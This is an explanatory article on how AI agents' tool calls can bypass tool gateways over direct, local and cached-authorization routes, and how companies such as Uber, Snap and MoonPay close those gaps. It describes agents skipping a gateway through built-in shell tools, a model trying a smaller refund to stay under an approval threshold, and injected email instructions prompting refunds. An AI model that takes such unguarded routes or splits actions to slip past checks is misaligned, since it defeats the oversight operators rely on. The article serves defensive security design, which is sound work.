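# How AI agents' tool calls bypass tool gateways, and how the gaps are closed

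## Tool calls, gateways and the rule that every call must be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model asks for an action with a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or issue a refund. Companies often put a tool gateway between their agents and the tools to authenticate, check, filter and log tool calls, but it can do this only for calls that reach it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools, also lets calls go elsewhere, as do the common frameworks for building agents. A call can go straight to a remote server, to a program on the same laptop, to a tool that the model's provider runs, to a function inside the agent's own process, or to another agent. A bypass path is any route by which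 a tool call takes effect without passing through the tool gateway.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, connected two agent runtimes to an external gateway but left the runtimes' own shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with those built-in tools and never consulted the gateway. When calls did go through the same gateway, successful attacks fell to zero for all 15 language models tested on eight attack scenarios. That result applies only to calls routed through the gateway, and the gateway itself does not force calls to go through it.

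### From the model's request to an effect

To call a tool, a language model writes the tool's name and arguments in a format that the surrounding software can parse. This request has no effect on the outside world until the application running the agent reads and routes it, and a program executes it. That program usually presents a credential (a key, a token or a logged-in account) to the system it is about to change.

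*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool-call cycle using an agent that writes documentation for source code. The agent first collects the lists of tools that its servers offer, in this case a file server and a server for fetching web pages. It then sends the user's prompt and the context to the model. As long as the model replies with tool requests, the agent makes each call, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer or the agent stops, for instance after a timeout.

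In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the application the user runs, the server is the program that offers tools, and the client is the part of the host that holds the connection to one server. The protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. It creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it also connects to a server for local files. The program that offers tools is called a server whether it runs as a subprocess on the user's laptop (the stdio transport) or as a service at a web address (Streamable HTTP).

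The host handles most of the security. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page makes it responsible for connection permissions, policy and consent, and keeps the full conversation there, where servers cannot see it. Bühler and colleagues point out that the protocol itself defines only messages and roles and leaves enforcement to the application and its engineers. None of the three roles is a gateway, so a gateway acts as a server towards the agent's client and, where the real tools are also MCP servers, as a client towards them. This works well technically, but the agent reaches the gateway only because somebody entered its address in the host's settings. If the settings also contain another server's address, the host will connect to that server too.

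Two messages do most of the work. With `tools/list` a client asks a server what tools it has, and with `tools/call` it asks the server to run one. Both use JSON-RPC, a convention in which each request carries a method name, parameters and a number that the reply repeats. A request to refund $400 could look like this, leaving out the metadata on protocol version and client capabilities that every request also carries:

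```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-2071", "amount": 400 }
  }
}
```

Since the protocol revision of July 28, 2026, each such message is self-contained. Before that, a client using Streamable HTTP first opened a session, and its later requests had to carry the session's identifier. The revision also requires two HTTP headers, one with the method and one with the tool's name, so that a gateway can route a call without opening the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers reject a request whose headers don't match its body. A refund's amount stays in the body unless the tool's developer has marked that parameter to be copied into its own header. So a gateway that reads only the two required headers can see that a call is a refund, but not whether it is for $4 or $4,000.

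### What a tool gateway does, and what a model proxy does

A gateway first authenticates the caller, because permissions depend on who is calling. It can then filter the tool list. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page allows the response to `tools/list` to vary with the caller's authorization, so a junior support worker's agent might not see a refund tool in its list. Filtering makes a forbidden call less likely, but a client can still send a `tools/call` with a tool name it got another way, so the gateway has to refuse forbidden calls when they arrive.

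Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway with a policy feature that runs outside the agent's code and became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The tutorial in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* puts a refund tool behind the gateway and permits refunds below $1,000, so the gateway allows a $500 call and denies a $2,000 call. The gateway also denies any action that no rule permits, and it logs each decision.

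AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how a gateway checks a $450 refund. The gateway receives the `tools/call` message and a signed token with facts about the user. From these it builds an authorization request with four parts: the principal (the user named in the token), the action (the refund tool), the resource (this gateway) and the context (the order number and the amount). It then checks the request against the rules and allows the call only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does.

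Two settings determine whether a gateway of this kind can block calls. AWS's policy engine has a mode, useful for testing, that evaluates calls and logs its decisions without enforcing them. Kodathala's gateway by default returns only a verdict, allow or deny, and the agent's runtime executes the call. A runtime that ignores the verdict, or never requests one, can still make the call. In Kodathala's optional forwarding mode, the gateway itself sends permitted calls to the tool and attaches the secret credential only after authorizing them.

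A model proxy relays requests to the model and returns the model's replies. It does not carry tool calls to tools, so it is a different component from a tool gateway, though vendors sell both under similar names. Tetrate's *LLM Gateway vs. AI Gateway vs. MCP Gateway* calls the model proxy an "LLM gateway" and gives it jobs such as authentication, failover and cost tracking for model calls. It also notes that "AI gateway" increasingly covers both model and tool traffic, so a buyer has to ask which traffic a product sold under that name carries.

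PolicyLayer's *What is an AI Gateway?* states that an AI gateway, in the model-traffic sense, never sees tool calls made over MCP. This is true of the `tools/call` message but slightly overstated for the model's request that leads to it. The model's reply, which contains the tool's name and arguments, passes through the model proxy, which could log it or strip it out. But the proxy cannot directly observe whether the host carried out the request, with what arguments, or under whose credential. If application code calls the refund tool without asking the model first, nothing passes through the proxy.

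### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea behind a gateway is much older than agents. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of those people would be able to write and run programs of their own. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. It validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of the references that the user or program may make. The report attaches three requirements to the mechanism that does the validating:

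- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every reference invokes it, always.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The check must be protected from tampering because anyone who can alter it can switch it off. It must also be small enough for someone to examine it and establish that it works correctly and that every call goes through it.

Anderson's explanation of "always" is the most useful one for gateways. If some programs run without the check, they are part of the security apparatus, and they too must resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Suppose a company's refund server accepts calls from its gateway and also from anywhere else on the network. The server is then part of the security apparatus, even if nobody intended it to be, and needs the same scrutiny as the gateway.

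The report works through a failure in the HIS 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to go through the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement suspended. This opened a second route to the same data, even though the register itself worked. The supervisor could not be relied on as the check, because with its supporting software it came to some 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and a number of penetration exercises had already defeated it.

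Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, states the requirement as a general design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper says the rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Reusing an earlier check to save time is suspect under this rule, and a system that does so must update the saved result whenever somebody's authority changes.

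In the same list of principles, Saltzer and Schroeder explain that gaps last so long because people do not try improper access paths in normal use, and so do not notice them. This is somewhat less true of agents, which pick their own route to a goal and may take an unguarded one during normal work, as the runtimes in Kodathala's test did.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, applies complete mediation to agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines. Every action leaves the agent's process through a gateway or the Kubernetes control interface, and either one authenticates the action, authorizes its arguments and logs it. The tool servers behind the gateway hold the cluster's credentials, and the agent has no network route to the cluster's control interface. This is a reference design, and the paper reports no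 measurements of how well it stops attacks. With or without measurements, a monitor's guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the monitor first. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) states this condition formally, and *Governed MCP* (2026), discussed in a later case, tests it by counting paths.

### A $400 refund through the gateway

Suppose a shop has a support agent that can issue refunds. The shop wants a person to approve any refund above $100, and its gateway enforces that rule. A refund server behind the gateway holds the key to the shop's account with a payment processor. A customer asks for a $400 refund on a broken appliance.

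1. The host sends the conversation to the model, along with the tool list it obtained from the gateway.
2. The model replies with a request for `issue_refund`, giving the order number and an amount of 400. No money has moved.
3. The host's client puts the request into a `tools/call` message and sends it to the gateway with a token that identifies the caller.
4. The gateway verifies the token and checks that this caller may use the refund tool at all.
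5. The gateway reads the amount, finds that 400 exceeds 100, holds the call and notifies a supervisor.
6. The supervisor looks at the order and approves. Had she refused, the gateway would have returned an error and the refund server would never have received the call.
7. The gateway forwards the call to the refund server, which instructs the payment processor using its own key. Only now does the $400 leave the account.
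8. The result travels back through the gateway, which logs it, to the host and the model, and the agent tells the customer.

MCP barely covers the hold in step 5. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny tool calls, but it deliberately standardizes no approval workflow, as *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) explains, so each gateway vendor supplies its own. TrueFoundry's *MCP Tool Approvals* describes a gateway that holds the call and notifies approvers much as above, but one approval then lets calls to that tool succeed for a configurable period, whereas in the running example it covers only one call. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered check. With an hour-long window, a supervisor who approves a $400 refund at noon may also have let through a refund at half past twelve she has never seen.

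An MCP server can request confirmation during a call. It responds to `tools/call` with a result marked "input required", and the client collects the answer and resends the call with the answer attached. For a refund, this is a weaker control than the supervisor's because the answer comes from the agent's side of the gateway. The gateway would have to trust that the host put the question to a suitable person.

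The form of a refusal also affects what the agent does next. The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes protocol errors, such as an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, such as an invalid date, and advises clients to pass execution errors to the model so it can correct itself and retry. A model told that "refunds above $100 need approval" may wait for approval, or it may try a smaller amount. Kodathala's gateway sends denials as protocol errors so the runtime cannot mistake them for results.

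### Five questions about any tool call

Five questions are enough to place any route that a call can take. For the refund above, they have these answers:

| Question | The $400 refund |
|---|---|
| Who sends the call? | The shop's support application, through its MCP client |
| Over what channel? | A request to the gateway, then another from the gateway to the refund server |
| Where does it run? | On the refund server, inside the shop's network |
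| Whose credential does it use? | The refund server's key to the payment processor |
| Which component could refuse it? | The host, the gateway, the refund server or the payment processor |

Suppose somebody leaves a copy of the payment key in the agent's environment, where the agent can also run shell commands. The same application still starts the refund, and the payment processor receives the same key. But the call now runs on the agent's machine and goes directly to the processor, so the gateway and the refund server drop out of the last row. The processor could still refuse the refund, but it probably has no record of the shop's $100 rule.

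That last row has to list the controls that can refuse a call, which are fewer than those that can observe it. A model proxy may have recorded the model's request, and a network log may show a connection to the processor, but neither would have stopped the refund. The row may also include controls behind the gateway. Podala Narasimha places some rules in the Kubernetes control interface, such as one that forbids an agent to scale a workload to zero. These rules apply even if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. Similarly, a refund limit at the payment processor would still apply if the shop's agent bypassed the gateway.

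### Bad rules and permitted misuse

A wrong refund may have passed through the gateway as designed, under a rule that did not express what the shop wanted, so it doesn't prove a bypass. For example, if the $100 threshold applies to each call separately, four $100 refunds on the same order total $400 without any of them exceeding it. Kodathala lists such sequences of permitted calls, which together produce an unwanted outcome, among the gateway's limits. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that whoever writes a policy has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. The system it proposes lets the parties state a total budget and makes the agent prove, before each payment, that the payment keeps within it. That would catch the four refunds, but not if the parties had written down the wrong budget. The paper concedes that enforcement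 cannot fix an agreement whose terms are wrong.

A call can also misuse an allowed channel. The rule is the one the shop wants and the call obeys it, but the call's purpose is bad. For example, a customer might invent a broken item to talk the agent into an $80 refund, or hidden instructions in an email might prompt the agent to send one. Bühler and colleagues call this the "semantic gap" or "unauthorized misuse", and treat it as something access control cannot prevent. A gateway can't detect the deception, but it can limit the damage by capping amounts and the number of calls.

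The shop can usually tell these failures apart by comparing the payment processor's records with the gateway's log. If the processor shows a refund that the gateway has no entry for, the call bypassed the gateway, unless the log lost the entry, which is worth ruling out. If the gateway marked a refund "allowed" but the shop's written policy forbids it, that suggests a bad rule. If the refund was marked "allowed" and fits the policy, but the shop still regrets it, somebody misused a permitted channel, and changing the routing would not have prevented it.

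## Company gateways at Uber, Snap and MoonPay, and servers that still answer direct calls

The simplest way to bypass a gateway is for the agent's MCP client to call a remote server at the server's own address instead of the gateway's. Uber, Snap and MoonPay have each described a gateway that they built or bought as the normal route between their agents and their tools. When a call skips the gateway, the result depends mostly on the server that receives it.

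### Three gateways in use

On October 1, 2026, the ride-hailing company Uber reported that its MCP Gateway hosted over 800 servers and over 5,000 tools. Many of these are wrappers around existing services. Uber runs thousands of internal services, which other programs call over HTTP or protocols made for traffic between services, such as gRPC. The gateway's registry lists the servers, their tools and their owners. Its proxy translates each MCP call into the protocol of the service behind the tool and converts the reply back.

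A program called AutoCrawler fills the registry. On a fixed schedule, it scans Uber's store of interface definitions, the files that declare which calls a service accepts, and generates tools from them. It also queries the MCP servers that teams wrote themselves. Every tool it finds enters the registry switched off. Because AutoCrawler works from Uber's own records, it would presumably miss a server that an engineer runs outside those records or one that another company hosts.

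The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, an industry body's write-up of a talk by two of Uber's agent platform leads, lists the checks. Authentication is on by default for sensitive data, a redaction service strips personal information from tool outputs, and guardrails block writes to critical services and log what they let through. Third-party servers face stricter gating than internal ones. The write-up's line "Nothing reaches production through a side door" describes how tools are published, not how agents call them. Each change is submitted as a pull request (a proposed code change) and passes a security scan before deployment. Uber's coding agents use a command-line program, AIFX, to add local or remote MCP servers, and the write-up doesn't say whether a remote server added this way has to sit behind the gateway.

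Uber says in its post that the gateway powers all MCP interactions at the company. But the translation leaves the underlying services unchanged, so they presumably still accept ordinary HTTP and gRPC calls, which the rest of Uber's software needs. An agent that can run code and holds a suitable credential might call such a service without using MCP, in which case only the service's own authorization could block the call.

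Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes a smaller catalogue, with more than 60 servers and over 1,100 tools on the company's gateway. In the week ending October 11, 2026, employees and the in-house agent Casper made about 1.6 million tool calls through it, and automated workloads make several million more each week.

An early failure shaped the design. One of the first servers Snap tested worked on an engineer's machine, but the call failed as forbidden when it went through a central gateway. The receiving service's logs listed the caller as the MCP server's service account, not the engineer. Snap's internal service-to-service authentication identifies only the immediate caller, so if A calls B and B calls C, C receives B's identity but not A's.

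Snap therefore requires a call made on somebody's behalf to carry both the person's identity and the agent's. For a restricted tool, the gateway refuses the call unless both have access. Casper, for example, can't use one team's tool on behalf of somebody outside that team, and it can use only the tools Snap has granted it, even if the person has access to more. Registered agents start with read-only permissions, and they need approval from both their own team and the tool's owner to use a destructive tool.

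An Agent Attestation Token identifies both the original requester and the calling agent. Only a few trusted services, including Casper, can obtain a token that names someone else as the requester, and each must first establish who that requester is. For a request that starts in Slack, Snap verifies Slack's signature on the message and looks up the sender before it issues the token. The gateway reads the token, checks access, and forwards the token with the call.

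At Snap, teams bring servers to the gateway. In the summer of 2026, a data platform team created a new server and had it live within a week. MoonPay, a payments company with more than 30 million customers, had a harder problem because unlisted connections already existed. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, which MoonPay wrote with its vendor Speakeasy, the security team began with controls in the web browser. Employees then connected their assistants, which were approved software, to email, calendars and messaging through MCP, and the browser controls could not detect those connections. The team had no reliable inventory of the servers in use and no audit trail of what agents did through them.

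MoonPay now governs more than 200 servers, and its gateway has brokered over 5,000 connections. The gateway sets permissions per server, tool and team. Policies check for cardholder data, secrets, prompt injection and destructive commands, and they can start in a log-only mode. Speakeasy uses runtime hooks, pieces of code in the agent's own path to its tools, to find unregistered servers, including those that no company record mentions. This presumably works only in agent applications where the hooks are installed.

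Speakeasy's own version of the story differs from the joint account in two relevant places. Speakeasy says the audit logs record "every tool call", while the joint account limits this to calls handled through the control plane, Speakeasy's name for the whole product. The architecture supports only the narrower claim. Speakeasy also credits verifiable client identities with keeping unapproved servers blocked. Such an identity lets a gateway recognise the application calling it, but can't stop that application from calling another server. Those calls have to be blocked in the client or on the network, and the joint account presents client identities and blocking as separate claims.

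### An address and a credential

A server that uses Streamable HTTP accepts every message at a single web address, and MCP does not require an intermediary between the server and the client. To use a remote server, an employee typically pastes its address into the agent application's settings and logs in through a browser window. The client then holds a token, and the gateway logs none of this.

Sometimes an agent needs only the address of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server to call it directly. The protocol's *Authorization* (2025) page makes authorization optional for implementations, and WorkOS, a company that sells login software, reports that it remains optional in the revision of July 28, 2026. Servers that support authorization use a subset of OAuth, the common web standard for letting one program act on a user's account in another. A separate authorization server issues tokens,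 and the MCP server, which holds the protected data, validates them.

The table below shows how a direct connection changes the answers to the five questions for the shop with the $100 refund threshold. The right-hand column is for a tool the shop doesn't run, such as a ticketing service's own MCP server.

| Question | The shop's refund server | A ticketing service's server |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the call? | The support application, through its MCP client | The same |
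| Over what channel? | One request straight to the refund server | One request over the internet to the service |
| Where does it run? | On the refund server, inside the shop's network | On the service's machines |
| Whose credential does it use? | The client's token, if the server wants one, then the server's key to the payment processor | A token for an account with the service |
| Which component could refuse it? | The host, a network rule, the refund server or the payment processor | The host, a network rule or the service |

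The host and the network rule are in both columns because a company can block direct connections without changing the server, through settings in the agent application or rules on outgoing traffic. Later cases describe these methods.

### What a gateway can read in a request

Web traffic is normally encrypted between the client and the server it connects to. If the client connects to the gateway, the gateway decrypts the request and can read all of it. If the client connects directly to the refund server, a firewall along the way can block the call, but it can usually detect only the destination's name and the volume of data, not which tool the client called. Some companies install their own certificates on employees' machines so that an inspection device can decrypt these direct calls too.

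Under the 2026 revision, a request to refund $400 that arrives at the gateway would look roughly like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Mcp-Param-Amount: 400

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
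  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-2071", "amount": 400 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "SupportAgent", "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The protocol version, the method, the tool's name and the amount each appear in both a header and the body. The amount's header is optional, and the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* page allows such headers for strings, integers and true-or-false values but not for the general `number` type. A shop that wants its gateway to apply the $100 threshold using only the headers would therefore have to define the amount as an integer, perhaps in cents.

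If the header and body values don't match, or a required header is missing, the server must reject the request with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. Without this rule, a gateway could approve a request because its header names a harmless lookup tool, while the server runs the refund named in the body. The page's own example is a load balancer that routes requests by the header value while the server executes them by the body value.

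So a gateway that reads only headers depends on the server behind it to make the comparison, and servers on older protocol versions aren't required to. According to the page, intermediaries that enforce policy from these headers should first check the version header and reject a request if the version is older or absent. Tool names that don't fit into a plain header are encoded in Base64, and the gateway has to decode them before comparing them with a list of forbidden tools. A gateway that reads the whole body avoids most of these problems but has to do more processing.

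Replies have no comparable headers describing their contents, so a gateway that redacts personal data, as Uber's does, has to read the whole reply, whether it is one JSON object or a stream of events. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the release candidate, the 2026 revision also standardizes the names of the fields that hold a trace identifier, so that one identifier can be used to track a call from the host through the gateway to the server and beyond. That should make direct calls easier to find afterwards. If the refund server logs a call and the gateway has no entry with the same identifier, the call probably bypassed the gateway.

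### Closing the gap at the server

A company that runs its own servers can make them refuse direct calls, most simply by accepting traffic only from the gateway. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) describes such a design, in which clients see the gateway and the internal servers treat it as their trusted endpoint.

Companies usually use mutual TLS to enforce this with a stronger check than a network address. In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. Under mutual TLS the caller must do so too, and the refund server can be set to accept only the gateway's certificate. An agent on the same network can't connect without the matching private key, whatever token it has. Many companies get mutual TLS from a service mesh, an internal network layer that handles identity and routing between services. Snap's gateway runs inside a service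 mesh.

Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes a variant in which the company runs its 27 internal MCP servers, up from 13 in April 2026, behind Access, its own product for checking who is calling before a request reaches an application. Employees' agents connect through a single portal. If someone found a server's address and called it directly, Access would presumably still check the caller's identity, but the portal's rules on individual tools would not apply.

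A server behind Snap's gateway needs to know whether a call came through the gateway and on whose behalf it was made. The attestation token identifies only the person. The agent has the token before the gateway does, and the gateway passes on the same token, so a server that accepted it from any caller would also accept it from an agent that connected directly. The mesh can identify the immediate caller as the gateway but not the person behind the call, so the server needs both the mesh and the token.

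The second measure is to keep the real credentials away from the agent, as Kodathala's gateway does in its forwarding mode. Snap decided against storing its employees' tokens for services such as Jira in the gateway, because that would have meant building a second credential system. It keeps them in a service that its security team already ran, which adds them to calls from the MCP servers behind the gateway. Both locations prevent bypass about equally well, because the agent's direct call to the outside service fails if it has no usable key. This works only if nobody leaves a copy of the key in the agent's environment and employees can't get a new credential by logging in themselves.

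Audience binding deals with stolen or reused tokens. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require a client to name the server it wants a token for, and require the server to check that any token it receives was issued for it. If the support application has a token issued for the gateway, the refund server would reject it, so the gateway needs its own token to forward the call. WorkOS notes that implementers still widely omit both the client's statement and the server's check. Audience binding also works only if the authorization server supports it.

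Even a perfect audience check doesn't prevent the client from asking the authorization server for a token addressed to the refund server. If the authorization server issues one, the client's direct call is valid. So the shop has to configure the authorization server to issue such tokens only to the gateway.

### Servers that do not tell callers apart

All of these measures depend on something at the server's end that distinguishes the gateway from other callers, and many servers have no code for this. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 6,137 MCP servers and classed 2,846 (46.4%) as insecure because authorization was missing, cached or reused across calls. The share was 52% among servers aimed at developers.

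The study sorts servers by how they decide whether to run a tool. Some make no check. Many others authorize once, typically when a user first logs in to an outside service, then store the result and apply it to every later call, whoever sends it. Fewer tie the authorization to the caller and require a new one when the caller changes. Huang and colleagues call the failure to do so "caller identity confusion". They stress that it is not a flaw in the MCP specification, which lets developers decide which calls a stored authorization covers.

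Their tool, MCPAuthChecker, first searches a server's source code for the points where a `tools/call` message triggers code. These are hard to find because developers register tools in many ways. MCPAuthChecker covers seven registration patterns. From each point, it follows the paths to operations that touch files, the network, the operating system or a device, and flags any path that has no authorization check on the current call. Where the code contains some authorization logic but its effect is unclear, MCPAuthChecker sends the running server a controlled call and checks whether the call succeeds.

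The 46.4% figure is for software, and the risk in any one deployment depends on who can reach the server. The study assumes that a legitimate user has already completed the authorization and that an attacker can send calls to the server over a network. A flagged server that listens only to one program on one laptop is a much smaller concern than the same code at a shared address. Popular projects are affected too. In a preliminary look at 87 open-source MCP projects with over 1,000 GitHub stars each, 8 had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

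A server of this kind can't require calls to come through the gateway, because it treats the gateway like any other caller. Adding a gateway may even create the login that a direct call needs. Suppose the shop's refund server caches its authorization. The gateway makes the first legitimate call of the morning, and the server logs in to the payment processor. After that, a direct call from anywhere on the network runs under the same login, without a stolen credential. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing an earlier check closely fits this case, since the server saved the result without recording whom it was for.

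The lasting fix is to change the server's code so that it authorizes each request based on who is calling. Until then, the company can put the server behind a service mesh or a small proxy that accepts only connections that present the gateway's certificate. The server still can't tell callers apart, but only the gateway can reach it, so the gateway has to distinguish one employee from another.

### Servers that another company runs

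None of this is available for a server that belongs to a software vendor. The shop can't make the ticketing service accept calls only from the shop's gateway unless the service offers that setting. But the shop can influence who gets a token by using an MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The extension lets the shop's identity provider, the system through which employees log in to their work applications, decide who gets one.

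The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page sets out the exchange:

1. The employee logs in to the agent application through the identity provider, and the application keeps the resulting proof of identity.
2. The application presents that proof to the identity provider and asks for access to a particular MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks company policy, such as the employee's group and role. If the policy permits it, the provider issues a short statement called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant).
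4. The application takes this to the authorization server of the MCP server's operator, which validates it and returns an access token.
5. The application calls the MCP server with the token.

If policy denies the request, the exchange stops at step 3 and the client never receives a token. In the standard flow, each employee authorizes each server individually, and the company has no central control over these authorizations.

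The Model Context Protocol maintainers have declared the extension stable, with Okta as the first identity provider. It is always opt-in. Anthropic has built it into its Claude applications and Microsoft into Visual Studio Code. Server support is still modest. Anthropic lists ten connectors that a company can provision this way, including those for Asana, Figma, Notion and Slack. Atlassian, also on the list, described its support as a private beta, in which it validates the identity provider's statement and then issues its own tokens with their own limits.

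The identity provider decides whether this person, using this application, may connect to this server. It has no part in step 5, so it receives no tool names or amounts. A company that approves Claude for the ticketing service has therefore authorized a direct connection that bypasses the tool gateway. To keep the gateway in the path, the company would have to make the gateway the client in this exchange and have the identity provider reject the employees' own applications.

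Withdrawing an employee's access at the identity provider may not take effect immediately across all clients, although the extension's documentation states that it does. The client doesn't check with the identity provider before each call, so an access token that the service has already issued would probably keep working until it expires or the service cancels it. Short token lifetimes would limit that delay.

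The larger gap is any credential obtained outside the exchange. If the ticketing service still lets people log in individually, an employee can connect a personal or work account through the ordinary consent screen, and the identity provider's policy won't apply. The server's operator can declare that clients must use the enterprise flow, but doesn't have to. API keys that employees created earlier are also outside the exchange. Speakeasy warns that removing a server from an application's settings while leaving its credential in place makes the connection easier to restore. The company also has to revoke the key at the service.

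## Local tool servers that the client starts itself

A call that goes straight to a remote server still crosses a network, where a firewall can at least record its destination. If the tool server runs on the same laptop as the agent, the call may never touch the network. Desktop and coding agents load such servers from a configuration file. For a local version of the shop's refund server, the file might contain this:

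```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "refunds": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["refund-server.js"],
      "env": { "PAYMENT_KEY": "${PAYMENT_KEY}" }
    }
  }
}
```

The entry gives a command to run instead of the web address that a remote server's entry would give. The last line passes the payment key to the server as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code treats any entry without a declared type as a local server.

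About half of public MCP servers can be installed locally. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) counted all 24,135 servers in the official registry on August 22, 2026. Of these, 43.6% existed only as packages to install locally, 49.7% only as remote services, and 5.1% in both forms. Local-only servers had been the larger group 39 days earlier, at 50.4%. Their number rose from 8,340 to 10,530 over that period, but the number of remote servers grew faster.

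These figures come from what developers declare when they publish a server, so they don't measure use. When Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen local servers from the listings, once each and without credentials or repairs, only 195 completed the opening exchange. The registry also wouldn't include a server that a company wrote for itself, such as the shop's.

### One subprocess, one message per line

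According to the Model Context Protocol page on the stdio transport, the client launches the server as a subprocess, and the two communicate over the subprocess's standard streams. These are the input, output and error channels that the operating system gives a program when it starts. A program that starts another can keep the other end of each channel, as an MCP client does with the server.

With the refund server, a session goes like this:

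1. The agent application reads the configuration entry and runs `node refund-server.js`, with the payment key in the new process's environment.
2. The client may send a `server/discover` message to find out which protocol versions the server supports. If it gets silence or an unfamiliar error, it assumes an older server and falls back to the opening handshake that earlier versions required.
3. The client writes a `tools/list` request to the server's input and reads the list of tools from its output.
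4. The model asks for a refund, and the client writes the `tools/call` request to the server's input as a single line.
5. The server reads the line, instructs the payment processor, and writes a reply with the same request number to its output.
6. At the end of the session the client closes the server's input stream, waits for the server to exit, and terminates it by force if it doesn't.

The line in step 4 would be roughly this:

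```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"issue_refund","arguments":{"order_id":"A-2071","amount":400},"_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28","io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}
```

Each message ends with a newline, so it can't contain one elsewhere. Replies, progress notices and other notifications share the server's output stream, and the client sorts them by their identifiers. The server may write log messages to its error stream, but the client may ignore them, so the transport doesn't guarantee a record of the call.

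How a client stops and restarts a local server matters when the server moves money. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code stops a server by sending an interrupt signal, a termination signal 100 milliseconds later, and a kill signal 400 milliseconds after that. A refund server that is still waiting for the payment processor therefore has half a second to finish. Under the specification, the client should restart a server that exits unexpectedly and may retry any lost requests. If the server crashed after instructing the processor but before replying to the client, a retry could refund the customer twice unless the server or the processor detects the duplicate.

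### Why a network gateway can't see the call

A gateway can route a tool call sent over HTTP by its address and headers. The *stdio* transport has "no header layer", according to its page in the Model Context Protocol specification of July 28, 2026, and the protocol version, method and tool name are all inside the JSON message.

A gateway that reads whole messages also misses the call, because the message never reaches it. The operating system moves the line from one process to the other within the laptop's memory, and no packet leaves the machine. Neither process opens a network socket for the exchange, and the server has no network address. The line is unencrypted text that any component between the two processes could read, but the standard arrangement has no such component. Products like Docker MCP Gateway, the subject of the next case, add one by running local servers on the client's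 behalf.

The host application handles the call and can block it, because it writes the line that carries the call to the server. According to VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers*, the editor by default prompts the user to approve each MCP tool call. A model proxy still receives only the model's request and, after the money has moved, the host's report of the result.

To issue the refund, the refund server itself has to contact the payment processor over the internet, and a company firewall may well notice that connection. How much the connection reveals depends on where the traffic is inspected. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that checks coding agents' actions as they reach the operating system. At that level, a network request is only a connection to an IP address and port, usually with encrypted content, so installing a software package looks the same as sending stolen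 data to an attacker. The system therefore forces all outgoing traffic through a proxy that examines each request's HTTP method, web address and body.

Such a proxy would show the shop that somebody had asked the payment processor to return $400, but not which tool was used. A refund tool and an order-cancellation tool might send the processor identical requests. One tool call might also produce several requests, or none if the tool only edits a file on the laptop. The processor has no more information than the proxy. Huang and colleagues point out that the systems behind an MCP server authorize requests on the server's identity alone, and can't tell which agent prompted a request or for what purpose.

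The shop could still enforce its $100 limit at this point, but it would have to write the rule in terms of the payment processor's interface. Every other service that local servers use would need its own rule.

### The user's files, environment and keys

A local server runs as a subprocess of the client, normally under the same account, so it has the same privileges as the client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients warn users of this. The refund server needs a payment key and an internet connection, but unless something restricts it, it can also read the employee's documents, SSH keys and saved logins for cloud services. It may also receive other secrets in environment variables, which a subprocess inherits from its parent unless the parent filters them.

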